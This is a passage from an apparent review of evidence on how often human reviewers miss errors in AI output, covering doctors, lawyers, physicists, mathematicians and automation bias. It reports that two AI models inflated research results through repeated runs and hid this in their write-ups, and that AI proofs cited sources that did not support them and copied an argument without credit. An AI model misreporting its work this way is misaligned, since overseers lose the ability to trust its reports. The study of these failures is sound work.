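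It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to bad advice and how much to the lack of good advice. Every participant had access to AI, so the physicians given flawed advice on three cases also missed the good advice the other group received on them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning compared with conventional resources. If good advice helps that little, bad advice caused most of the gap. But the article also mentions more recent work suggesting larger benefits for doctors with AI training, which everyone in this trial had. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

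The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes other research that found similar deference among radiologists reading mammograms. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of ways to reduce this deference.

### Evidence that doctors resist wrong advice

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). In it, 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI model, which came with various kinds of explanation.

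Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong and a language model explained its answer in fluent prose, but lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, which suggests that clinical practice protects doctors in a way medical knowledge alone may not. Xu's explanation is that experts can check the AI's reasoning against what they already know, whereas less experienced people treat the reasoning as part of the evidence.

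The physicians were less resistant when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. This may partly explain the poor results in the message simulation, where every message came with a finished reply. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing an AI system's answer. That seems feasible for a diagnosis, but it is harder to do with patient messages, because a doctor who has already worked out a reply has less use for a draft.

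*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) followed this order and studied natural errors. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers from an AI system called CORA, with the textbook and guideline passages it cited, and could change their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a Meta model that hospitals can run themselves.

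CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. With its help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA gave a wrong answer in 48 decisions where the physician had the right one, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%).

That figure is fairly encouraging, but it covers only questions that the physicians could answer alone. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The figure leaves out 44 of those 92, in which the physician also started with a wrong answer and never found the right one. Over all 92 decisions, physicians finished with the right answer 34% of the time. The experiment can therefore support the claim that doctors resist about two-thirds of wrong advice if those 44 decisions are excluded, or that they end up wrong about two-thirds of the time when the AI is wrong if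 they are included.

The second claim resembles the result of the message simulation, but it isn't quite a miss rate, because a physician could end up with a wrong answer that differs from CORA's. It also includes failures by physicians who didn't know the answer themselves. For a patient, though, it may matter little whether the doctor was talked out of the right answer or never knew it.

Those 44 shared failures are more than chance would produce. Working alone, the physicians were wrong in 29% of decisions and CORA in 12.5%, so if their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. Presumably some questions were hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues point out that a second opinion reduces error only if it fails on different cases from the first. The overlap therefore limits how well doctors can check AI, since the AI's errors are concentrated in the cases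 where doctors are also weakest.

Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the passages CORA cited supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to agree with it may have read the passages more generously. They were also told not to look anything up, so they couldn't check a doubtful citation as they might at work.

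Pathologists, who examine tissue samples for disease, also did well in one recent trial, although they were working with images rather than written advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist did worse by adopting its wrong answer.

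In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. Wrong AI output overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments. The share of wrong outputs that misled an expert was higher, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. The experts rarely switched between above and below 25%. When they did, the AI output led them from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times.

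### How far the experiments resemble practice

The error rates in these studies are among their least realistic features. The AI was wrong in 22% of the drafts in the message simulation and in half the cases for Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group, compared with 2% of observations in the lung pathology trial. Frequent errors may make reviewers more careful, but Biro and colleagues suggest that even the physicians in their study relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors could miss a larger share of errors in practice, where errors may be much rarer, although there would be fewer to miss.

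Other features could make the experiments harder than real work. Most randomised studies of AI help with diagnosis use fixed written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, so participants can't examine the patient, ask another question or call the next day. A family doctor who knew the child with ketoacidosis might already know about the diabetes, or might phone the parents. But written cases could also be easier than real work, because they usually give the doctor the important facts in a few paragraphs. In a consultation, the doctor has to get those facts from the patient, and wrong advice could affect which questions the doctor asks.

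None of these studies used the strongest models available in late 2026, either. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Llama-4 Scout from 2025. The models' age matters less for planted errors, since a doctor who overlooks signs of a blood clot in one model's draft could do so in any model's. But newer models make fewer mistakes, and may make different kinds. Doctors who have seen a model do well for months may also trust it more than participants trust an unfamiliar tool in an experiment.

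Evidence from consultations with real patients is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, where some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA. To check whether these physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared their clinical notes with those of physicians who worked without it. A classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart barely better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians were not copying the AI. It is weaker evidence that they were catching its errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments usually matched the physicians' own.

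## How often do errors in factual, scientific and mathematical answers get past reviewers?

Most factual, scientific and mathematical answers have no measured miss rate comparable to the 39% in the Stack Overflow study or the two-thirds in the simulation of patients' messages. The evidence is less direct and comes mostly from court decisions about invented citations, scores on difficult tests and disagreements between experts who graded the same proof. It suggests that people miss errors even when checking would take a minute, and that specialists also mark correct answers as wrong.

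### Invented legal citations

Lawyers keep signing and filing documents that cite court cases an AI model has made up, even though anyone with access to a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists. In Mata v. Avianca, an early and well-known example, a lawyer relied on ChatGPT and cited invented case law to a federal court in New York, which ruled on the matter in June 2023. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin includes the ruling in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of court decisions about AI-invented material.

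Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports an estimated 712 such decisions by the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The company Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

The count proves that invented cases get past reviewers, but like the counts of later fixes to merged code, it can't be used to measure how often. It leaves out invented cases that lawyers notice and delete before filing, as well as those that the judge and the opposing lawyers also overlook. Charlotin acknowledges that the full number of fake citations must be larger. The database also includes people who represented themselves, so not every entry is a lawyer's mistake.

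The growth in cases is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Law360 Canada (2026) describes a search for Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations. It found seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careless, but the numbers would also rise if more lawyers used AI or more judges looked up the citations.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that legal search tools, which retrieve documents before they answer, hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates measure how often the tools make errors, not how often lawyers miss them.

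Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to catch, because a lawyer can find them by looking up the case name. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, points out that Charlotin's categories include false quotations from real cases and misrepresentations of what those cases decided. A lawyer has to read the case to find these errors, so they are probably more likely to get past reviewers and less likely to appear in the count when they do.

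### Graduate-level science

Looking things up helps less when it takes years of training to understand the answer. GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, provided an early measure of this effect. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not give away the answers.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65% on questions with four options, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access. Random guessing would score 25%. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the non-specialists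 about 12%.

GPQA tests how well people answer questions, and somebody who can't solve a problem may still spot a flaw in another person's solution. The question writers also tried to stump non-specialists, so the gap between specialists and non-specialists is probably wider than it would be for ordinary science questions. But a reviewer who has no independent idea of the answer to seven questions in eight can judge those answers by little except how convincing the explanation sounds.

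When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on it, only a little above the non-specialists. The best models of late 2026 can do calculations that would take a leading specialist much of a day. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems and their solutions from researchers across theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got the right final answer on 49.

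Astra's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers as wrong. The team then went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, and in each of these cases the physicists found a subtle error in their own solution. The corrected solutions showed that Astra's answers were right, so some of the people best qualified to judge them had raised false alarms.

"Several" isn't a rate, and the team rechecked answers only when Astra and the expert disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to revisit it. That could happen when a problem adapts a published calculation. On one problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker models used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without modifying them, and a hurried person could do the same. The grading also covered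 only final answers, so a faulty derivation that led to the right number would have passed.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit, in which physicists examined six widely used tests. For four of the tests, the auditors reviewed all 250 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had been marked wrong on every attempt in a trial run. The model was at fault on 12 of them. The question or the answer key was defective in 143 cases, and the grading was wrong in the other 95.

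Most of the grading errors came from programs that compare formulas. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the same quantity as √6P/18. The questions and answer keys, which people wrote, also contained errors. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test built from experts' original questions, 86 of the 98 apparent failures came from a defective question or key.

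These proportions overstate how often answer keys are wrong in general, because choosing questions that a good model failed also favors questions with wrong keys, as happened with the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*. Still, we should expect wrong keys to account for a larger share of apparent errors as models improve and make fewer real ones.

The remaining mistakes can be hard to spot. Ansari and colleagues describe a question that asked for the sum of three numbers associated with particle diagrams. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals (1/48, 1/16 and 1/128) instead. A reviewer could check the whole derivation of the three numbers and miss the error, which shows only when the final step is compared with the question.

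### Mathematical proofs

Unlike a numerical answer, a proof has to be read to be checked, and a single false step can invalidate it. The most careful exercise of this kind is First Proof, in which mathematicians use research problems they have solved but not yet published to test AI systems. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 AI-written proofs. Two or three specialists read each proof without knowing which system had produced it.

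The referees repeatedly found that the proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some proofs asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. One attempt at a probability problem relied on a false lemma that it attributed to the literature. The reviews give an explicit counterexample to the lemma, and all three referees recommended rejecting the proof.

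The project can't measure how many errors its referees missed, because it treats their verdicts as the ground truth. If every referee overlooked the same flaw, the proof would count as correct. The best available clue is how often graders disagree, since disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong or that they are applying different standards.

Referees disagree about proofs fairly often. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set built from the First Proof referee reports. Excluding one system whose proofs were full of errors left about 30 proofs, and the final set keeps only the 16 on which the referees agreed. Some of the disagreements were mild. On one proof in computability theory, for example, one referee wanted confusing wording fixed and the other considered the proof essentially flawless.

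In *IMProofBench* (2025), another test of research-level proofs, several mathematicians independently graded AI answers to 43 questions, which allowed 144 comparisons between pairs of graders.

| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final result was correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the answer showed mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| Whether the logic was incorrect | 66.7% |
| Overall progress, on a scale of 0 to 3 | 56.2% exact, 89.6% within one point |

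The graders agreed only 66.7% of the time on incorrect logic, the category that matters most here. Two people flagging half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time. If the graders were equally accurate on flawed and sound proofs and made their mistakes independently, 66.7% agreement would mean that each was wrong about one time in five. If they tended to make the same mistakes, their error rate would be higher.

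Some of these errors were false alarms. The second grader, who usually knew the topic less well than the person who set the question, sometimes rejected a proof because they didn't know of a result it cited. The First Proof referees found citations that sounded right but didn't support the claim, and a grader who takes such a citation on trust can miss the error. The only safe way to check an unfamiliar citation is to find the paper and read it, which is slow.

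Graders may not realise how debatable their verdicts are. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded AI proofs, judges could mark a verdict as uncertain, and found this useful for nearly correct proofs with subtle errors. They used this option for less than 3% of proofs. *IMProofBench* used different proofs and grading rules, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it would be surprising if only 3% of verdicts were open to dispute.

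More review effort helps up to a point. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. Where possible, two of them graded each proof and a third settled disagreements, but a flaw that both graders missed would not trigger a third review. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) suggests that an AI grader can pick up nuances that human experts overlook, which would be direct evidence of such misses. But its main figures are correlations between average human and AI grades, which can't show who was right about a particular proof.

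First Proof has started to account for referees' reading effort in its scoring. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that in the third round, released in October 2026, a wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank submission scored zero. Under these rules, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Another system, Siege, declined to submit anything for five problems, so the referees had five fewer doubtful proofs to read.

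### What computer-checked proofs leave to people

People no longer have to check the steps of some proofs. Lean, the best-known proof checker, is a program that verifies each step of an argument written in a formal language. It would reject the false lemma in the probability proof, and it would not accept the phrase "standard arguments" in place of a step. Several of the most important AI results of 2026 come with proofs checked in this way. Chandra and colleagues cite two: OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down) and a proof of a long-standing conjecture in percolation theory.

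Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A correct version would be "for every number N, there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime". If they leave out the words "larger than N", the pair 3 and 5 proves the statement for every N, and Lean would accept that proof even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

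That slip is easy to see in one sentence of English, but a research-level theorem may rest on dozens of formal definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 5 as 0 if the formula uses the type for natural numbers.

Reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than checking a long proof, and people can do it more carefully. But it takes the same kind of attention as the question about the three numbers, where every step was correct but the answer was to a different question. If an AI model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, somebody has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

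### AI-written research

Empirical research has no proof checker and often no answer key, so reviewers have to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Ordinary peer review does this unreliably. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a set of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that an AI-written manuscript passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Passing that review is weak evidence that the manuscript had no errors, though it doesn't mean that the reviewers missed any.

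In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used reviewers who knew the problem much better. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each one. For each question, an author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's version. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

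One question was how to detect when a model is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on the same question, could see that the agent had tried only a small fraction of the possible signals, and called the conclusion "a huge leap".

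AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agent was working, including this one. But they listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats. The human experts were better at judging which flaws were fatal.

The experiment included only two papers, both bad, so it can't show how well such experts separate good AI research from bad. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Someone who rejected every AI-written paper without reading it would have given the same verdicts, so the reviewers' detailed reasons are stronger evidence than their scores.

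Reviewers who know a field deeply can also spot borrowed ideas. One of the First Proof problems was a variant of a result that the mathematician Richard Schwartz had recently published. Two AI systems solved it by closely following his argument, down to the labels on his diagrams, without citing his paper. The referees, one of whom was evidently Schwartz, recognised the source. The proofs could easily have looked original to a reader who had never seen the paper.

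Even expert readers can't find what a write-up leaves out. The research organisation Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after allowing for the extra time its method took, and that Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both write-ups made the results look better than they were.

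Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The Epoch researchers found out from the transcripts, where both models had written that the reruns would inflate their scores. A reviewer with only Sol's write-up would have had to rerun the experiments to find out.

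## Why do trained reviewers miss errors they could have recognised?

Some errors are impossible for any reviewer to catch, such as reruns that a write-up never mentions. But lack of knowledge doesn't explain many of the misses described so far, because primary care doctors know what diabetic ketoacidosis looks like and lawyers know how to look up a case.

There are three main candidates. A reviewer may skip a check because it takes time or effort. The AI's answer may pull the reviewer's own judgment towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Or errors may be so rare that the reviewer's vigilance fades. A miss rate can't distinguish these causes from each other or from ignorance, because in every case the reviewer accepts a wrong answer. Other evidence can:

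| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The reviewer can't find the error even after learning that there is one |
| Skipped check | The reviewer finds the error once the check is cheap or compulsory |
| Anchoring | The reviewer judges correctly alone, but wrongly after seeing the AI's answer and examining the evidence |
| Rare errors | The reviewer catches the same kind of error more often when errors are common |

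Skipped checks and anchoring are the hardest causes to tell apart, because a reviewer who judges correctly alone but wrongly with AI may have skipped a check or anchored on the AI's answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, covers both.

Ignorance is easier to rule out as the cause of errors when the task is simple. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells and made almost no mistakes on most mixes. On the one mix where the AI's advice was misleading, participants who saw the advice made more errors than those who didn't.

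### Teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a similar test on professionals. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The screen listed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The suggestion was too harsh for teachers who saw four correct answers, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for those who saw one, where it was 2. The researchers also told teachers, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

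| Suggested mark | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label after adjustment, and about 14% larger in the raw averages. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions.

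The label matters less than it might seem from the 22%. The suggested mark was always three points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still left nearly half of that error in place on average. Teachers left even more of the error when the mark was lenient. Some of this is probably anchoring on the 5, but the study can't show how much because it had no group that marked the exercise without a suggestion.

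The experiment rules out some other causes. Teachers didn't need specialist knowledge to count correct answers, counting to five takes little effort, and each teacher judged only one suggested mark, so their vigilance had no time to fade. But they had little reason to take care, since the mark affected no real student and their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the AI only when it was harsh because they read strictness as a sign of competence. Based on a statistical analysis, they attribute most of the label's effect to how able teachers thought the grader was. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

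### Radiologists and a supposed AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect, though without using a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

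| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI suggestion was wrong. The rarity of errors can't explain this, because 30% of the test suggestions were wrong.

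The drop probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion for comparison. Some of the 12 mammograms might have been difficult anyway, and radiologists also lost the benefit of a correct suggestion on them. A wrong rating isn't necessarily a missed cancer, since inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which would lead to false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs further testing.

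The last column of the table shows that someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, more often than the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups and about as often as the very experienced one. This makes the radiologists' behaviour look less foolish, since deferring to a fairly accurate system can be sensible even though it means accepting all of its errors.

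A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked at brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, and the AI marked some harmless features as suspicious. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The AI's errors in these scans were false alarms, and the study doesn't show that experience protects readers equally well when the AI misses something.

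Other evidence suggests that experts often give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. This only partly conflicts with the mammography result, because a radiologist who underweights AI predictions will gain too little from the correct ones and still sometimes follow a wrong one.

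### When checking doesn't seem worth it

Regular AI users say they often choose not to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 of them for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), and they described checking less when the stakes were low, they were short of time, or the AI had been doing well. One recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

The researchers then gave 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent defects and remained highly confident. Many ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. So reviewers may skip a necessary check because they believe they have already checked, not only to save effort.

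*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) separated effort from trust in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. This suggests that people can check less without trusting the AI very much.

Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), looked at why service workers skip checks. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, who played roles such as marketing assistant or customer service agent. In one, participants read the correct details and then approved or rejected four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were wrong. One said the shop was open 24 hours a day, and the other offered free shipping on all orders when the offer covered only orders over $50. The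 researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that basic verification was enough and that no manager would look at their decisions.

Participants who felt less accountable for checking reported more complacency, meaning they deliberately neglected to check. Each extra point on the complacency scale multiplied the odds of accepting the false posts by about 1.7. Complacency made no significant difference to whether participants accepted the two correct posts, so complacent participants weren't just more likely to accept any post.

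Low accountability was most strongly linked to complacency when the task was complex and the workload was heavy. In another experiment, more complacent people were more likely to accept errors when the company judged staff on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results.

These findings fit the idea that people skip checks when they have little to lose, but the evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. The main analyses appear to rely on how accountable participants felt rather than on the instructions they were randomly assigned, and people who feel accountable may be more careful in general. Most participants were also online volunteers imagining a job, although one experiment recruited 160 people who worked in retail.

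Skipping a check can be the right choice. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and an error that gets through costs three hours to repair. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *r* is the share of errors that the check catches, *L* is the cost of an uncaught error and *C* is the cost of the check. If 20% of answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × 180 = 21.6 minutes, so it easily repays the 10 minutes. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, the check saves about two minutes and the reviewer should skip it. It would become worthwhile again only if an uncaught error cost about 14 hours or more.

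Weighing the time a check takes against the expected loss from an error can justify a programmer's glance at a throwaway script, but it rarely excuses a lawyer who files an invented citation. Looking up a case takes about a minute and almost always reveals whether the case exists, so at a 2% error rate the check is worthwhile if an invented case would set the lawyer back more than 50 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the person who does the checking is the one who suffers from the error. When a doctor saves ten minutes on a patient's message and misses a blood clot, most of the harm falls on the patient. Accountability to a manager makes the reviewer bear some of the loss.

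The reviewer also has to know *p*, which can change, for example when the questions get harder. A reviewer who stops checking because the AI has been reliable no longer collects the evidence that would reveal such a change. Visible failures still provide some of that evidence, but subtle errors go unnoticed.

### When errors are rare

Better models also make fewer errors, which may make reviewers more likely to miss each one that remains. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

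*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, a large shift in their criterion. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other things, did not change significantly, so they could still recognise the targets they missed. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller than the published average, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

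People also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking research in which searchers then looked at fewer objects per image. These misses differ from those in older vigilance research, where people often missed a brief signal while waiting for it. An X-ray, like an AI-written answer, stays on the screen until the person checking it moves on.

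Part of the shift is rational. For a reviewer who wants as few wrong verdicts as possible, the best criterion is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*,

where *p* is again the share of answers that are wrong and *d′* is sensitivity. The hypothetical reviewer from the first section, with a *d′* of 1.39, would get these results by following that rule:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Best criterion | Miss rate |
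|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 24% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 62% |
| 2% | 2.8 | 98% |

When only 2% of answers are wrong, most suspicious-looking answers are fine, so this reviewer would make the fewest mistakes by flagging almost nothing. That is sensible if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does 49 times as much harm, the best criterion at 2% goes back to 0 and the miss rate returns to 24%. People who shift their criterion because errors are rare, without allowing for how serious those errors are, will miss far too many of them.

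It isn't clear how strongly the effect applies to AI-written answers. The experiments used images, shapes and letters, and the effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks without feedback, it disappeared or reversed, as people counted more things as targets. Reviewers of AI answers rarely get immediate feedback on their verdicts, which could protect them from the effect. But they may still learn in other ways that errors are rare, such as from months of using a model that works.

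Evidence from real breast screening, where about three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, fits the laboratory results. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of screening images with an unusually high proportion of cancers. They caught markedly more of the cancers than the original screeners had, and raised more false alarms. A shift in criterion would produce both changes, though the two groups also worked under different conditions.

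### How far experience, time and training protect

Experience helps most against anchoring. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, although they still failed more than half the time. We have less evidence that experience helps with the other causes. Among the retail workers, years of experience were not significantly linked to complacency. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that both trained radiologists and airport screeners show it. This makes sense if experience mainly adds knowledge, since knowledge doesn't reduce the effort of checking or make errors more common.

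Other qualifications don't reliably help either. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who were under 51, those who held postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, but had no clear effect on their counterparts. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who know technology well oversee it better.

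More time helps only if reviewers spend it on a check that could reveal the error. The contractors in the CriticGPT research spent about 50 minutes on each code review and still missed many bugs. AI can also reduce the time people choose to spend. In the breast screening study, AI support cut the average time for two radiologists to read an exam from 21 seconds to 13. The share of cancers they caught fell by 7%, but they became better at clearing healthy women.

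The evidence on training is thin. After twenty hours of instruction in using AI, the physicians in Pakistan still did worse when its advice was wrong. A warning had some effect in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where 93% of people told about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who weren't. But noticing that an AI makes errors is easier than catching each one. Megalokonomou argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that training has to show people how and when their judgment is likely to fail. In August 2026, she and her colleagues were still developing a course for teachers to do this.

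## Do long and assertive answers hide errors better?

An assertive tone seems to hide factual errors, at least from crowdworkers. Longer explanations make lay people more confident in an answer whether it is right or wrong. People tend to rate answers somewhat higher when they agree with the user, but there is little direct evidence on whether agreement hides errors.

Many studies measure only which answers people prefer, so they can't show whether style affects error detection. A rater may prefer a well-organised answer and still notice as many mistakes in it as in a less organised one.

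### Assertiveness

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured both length and assertiveness. They asked five language models for how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, and added instructions about tone that were hidden from the crowdworkers judging the answers. One told the model to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, and another to sound authoritative and very knowledgeable. The crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, using Wikipedia or Google to check. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate how many actually contained errors.

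| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
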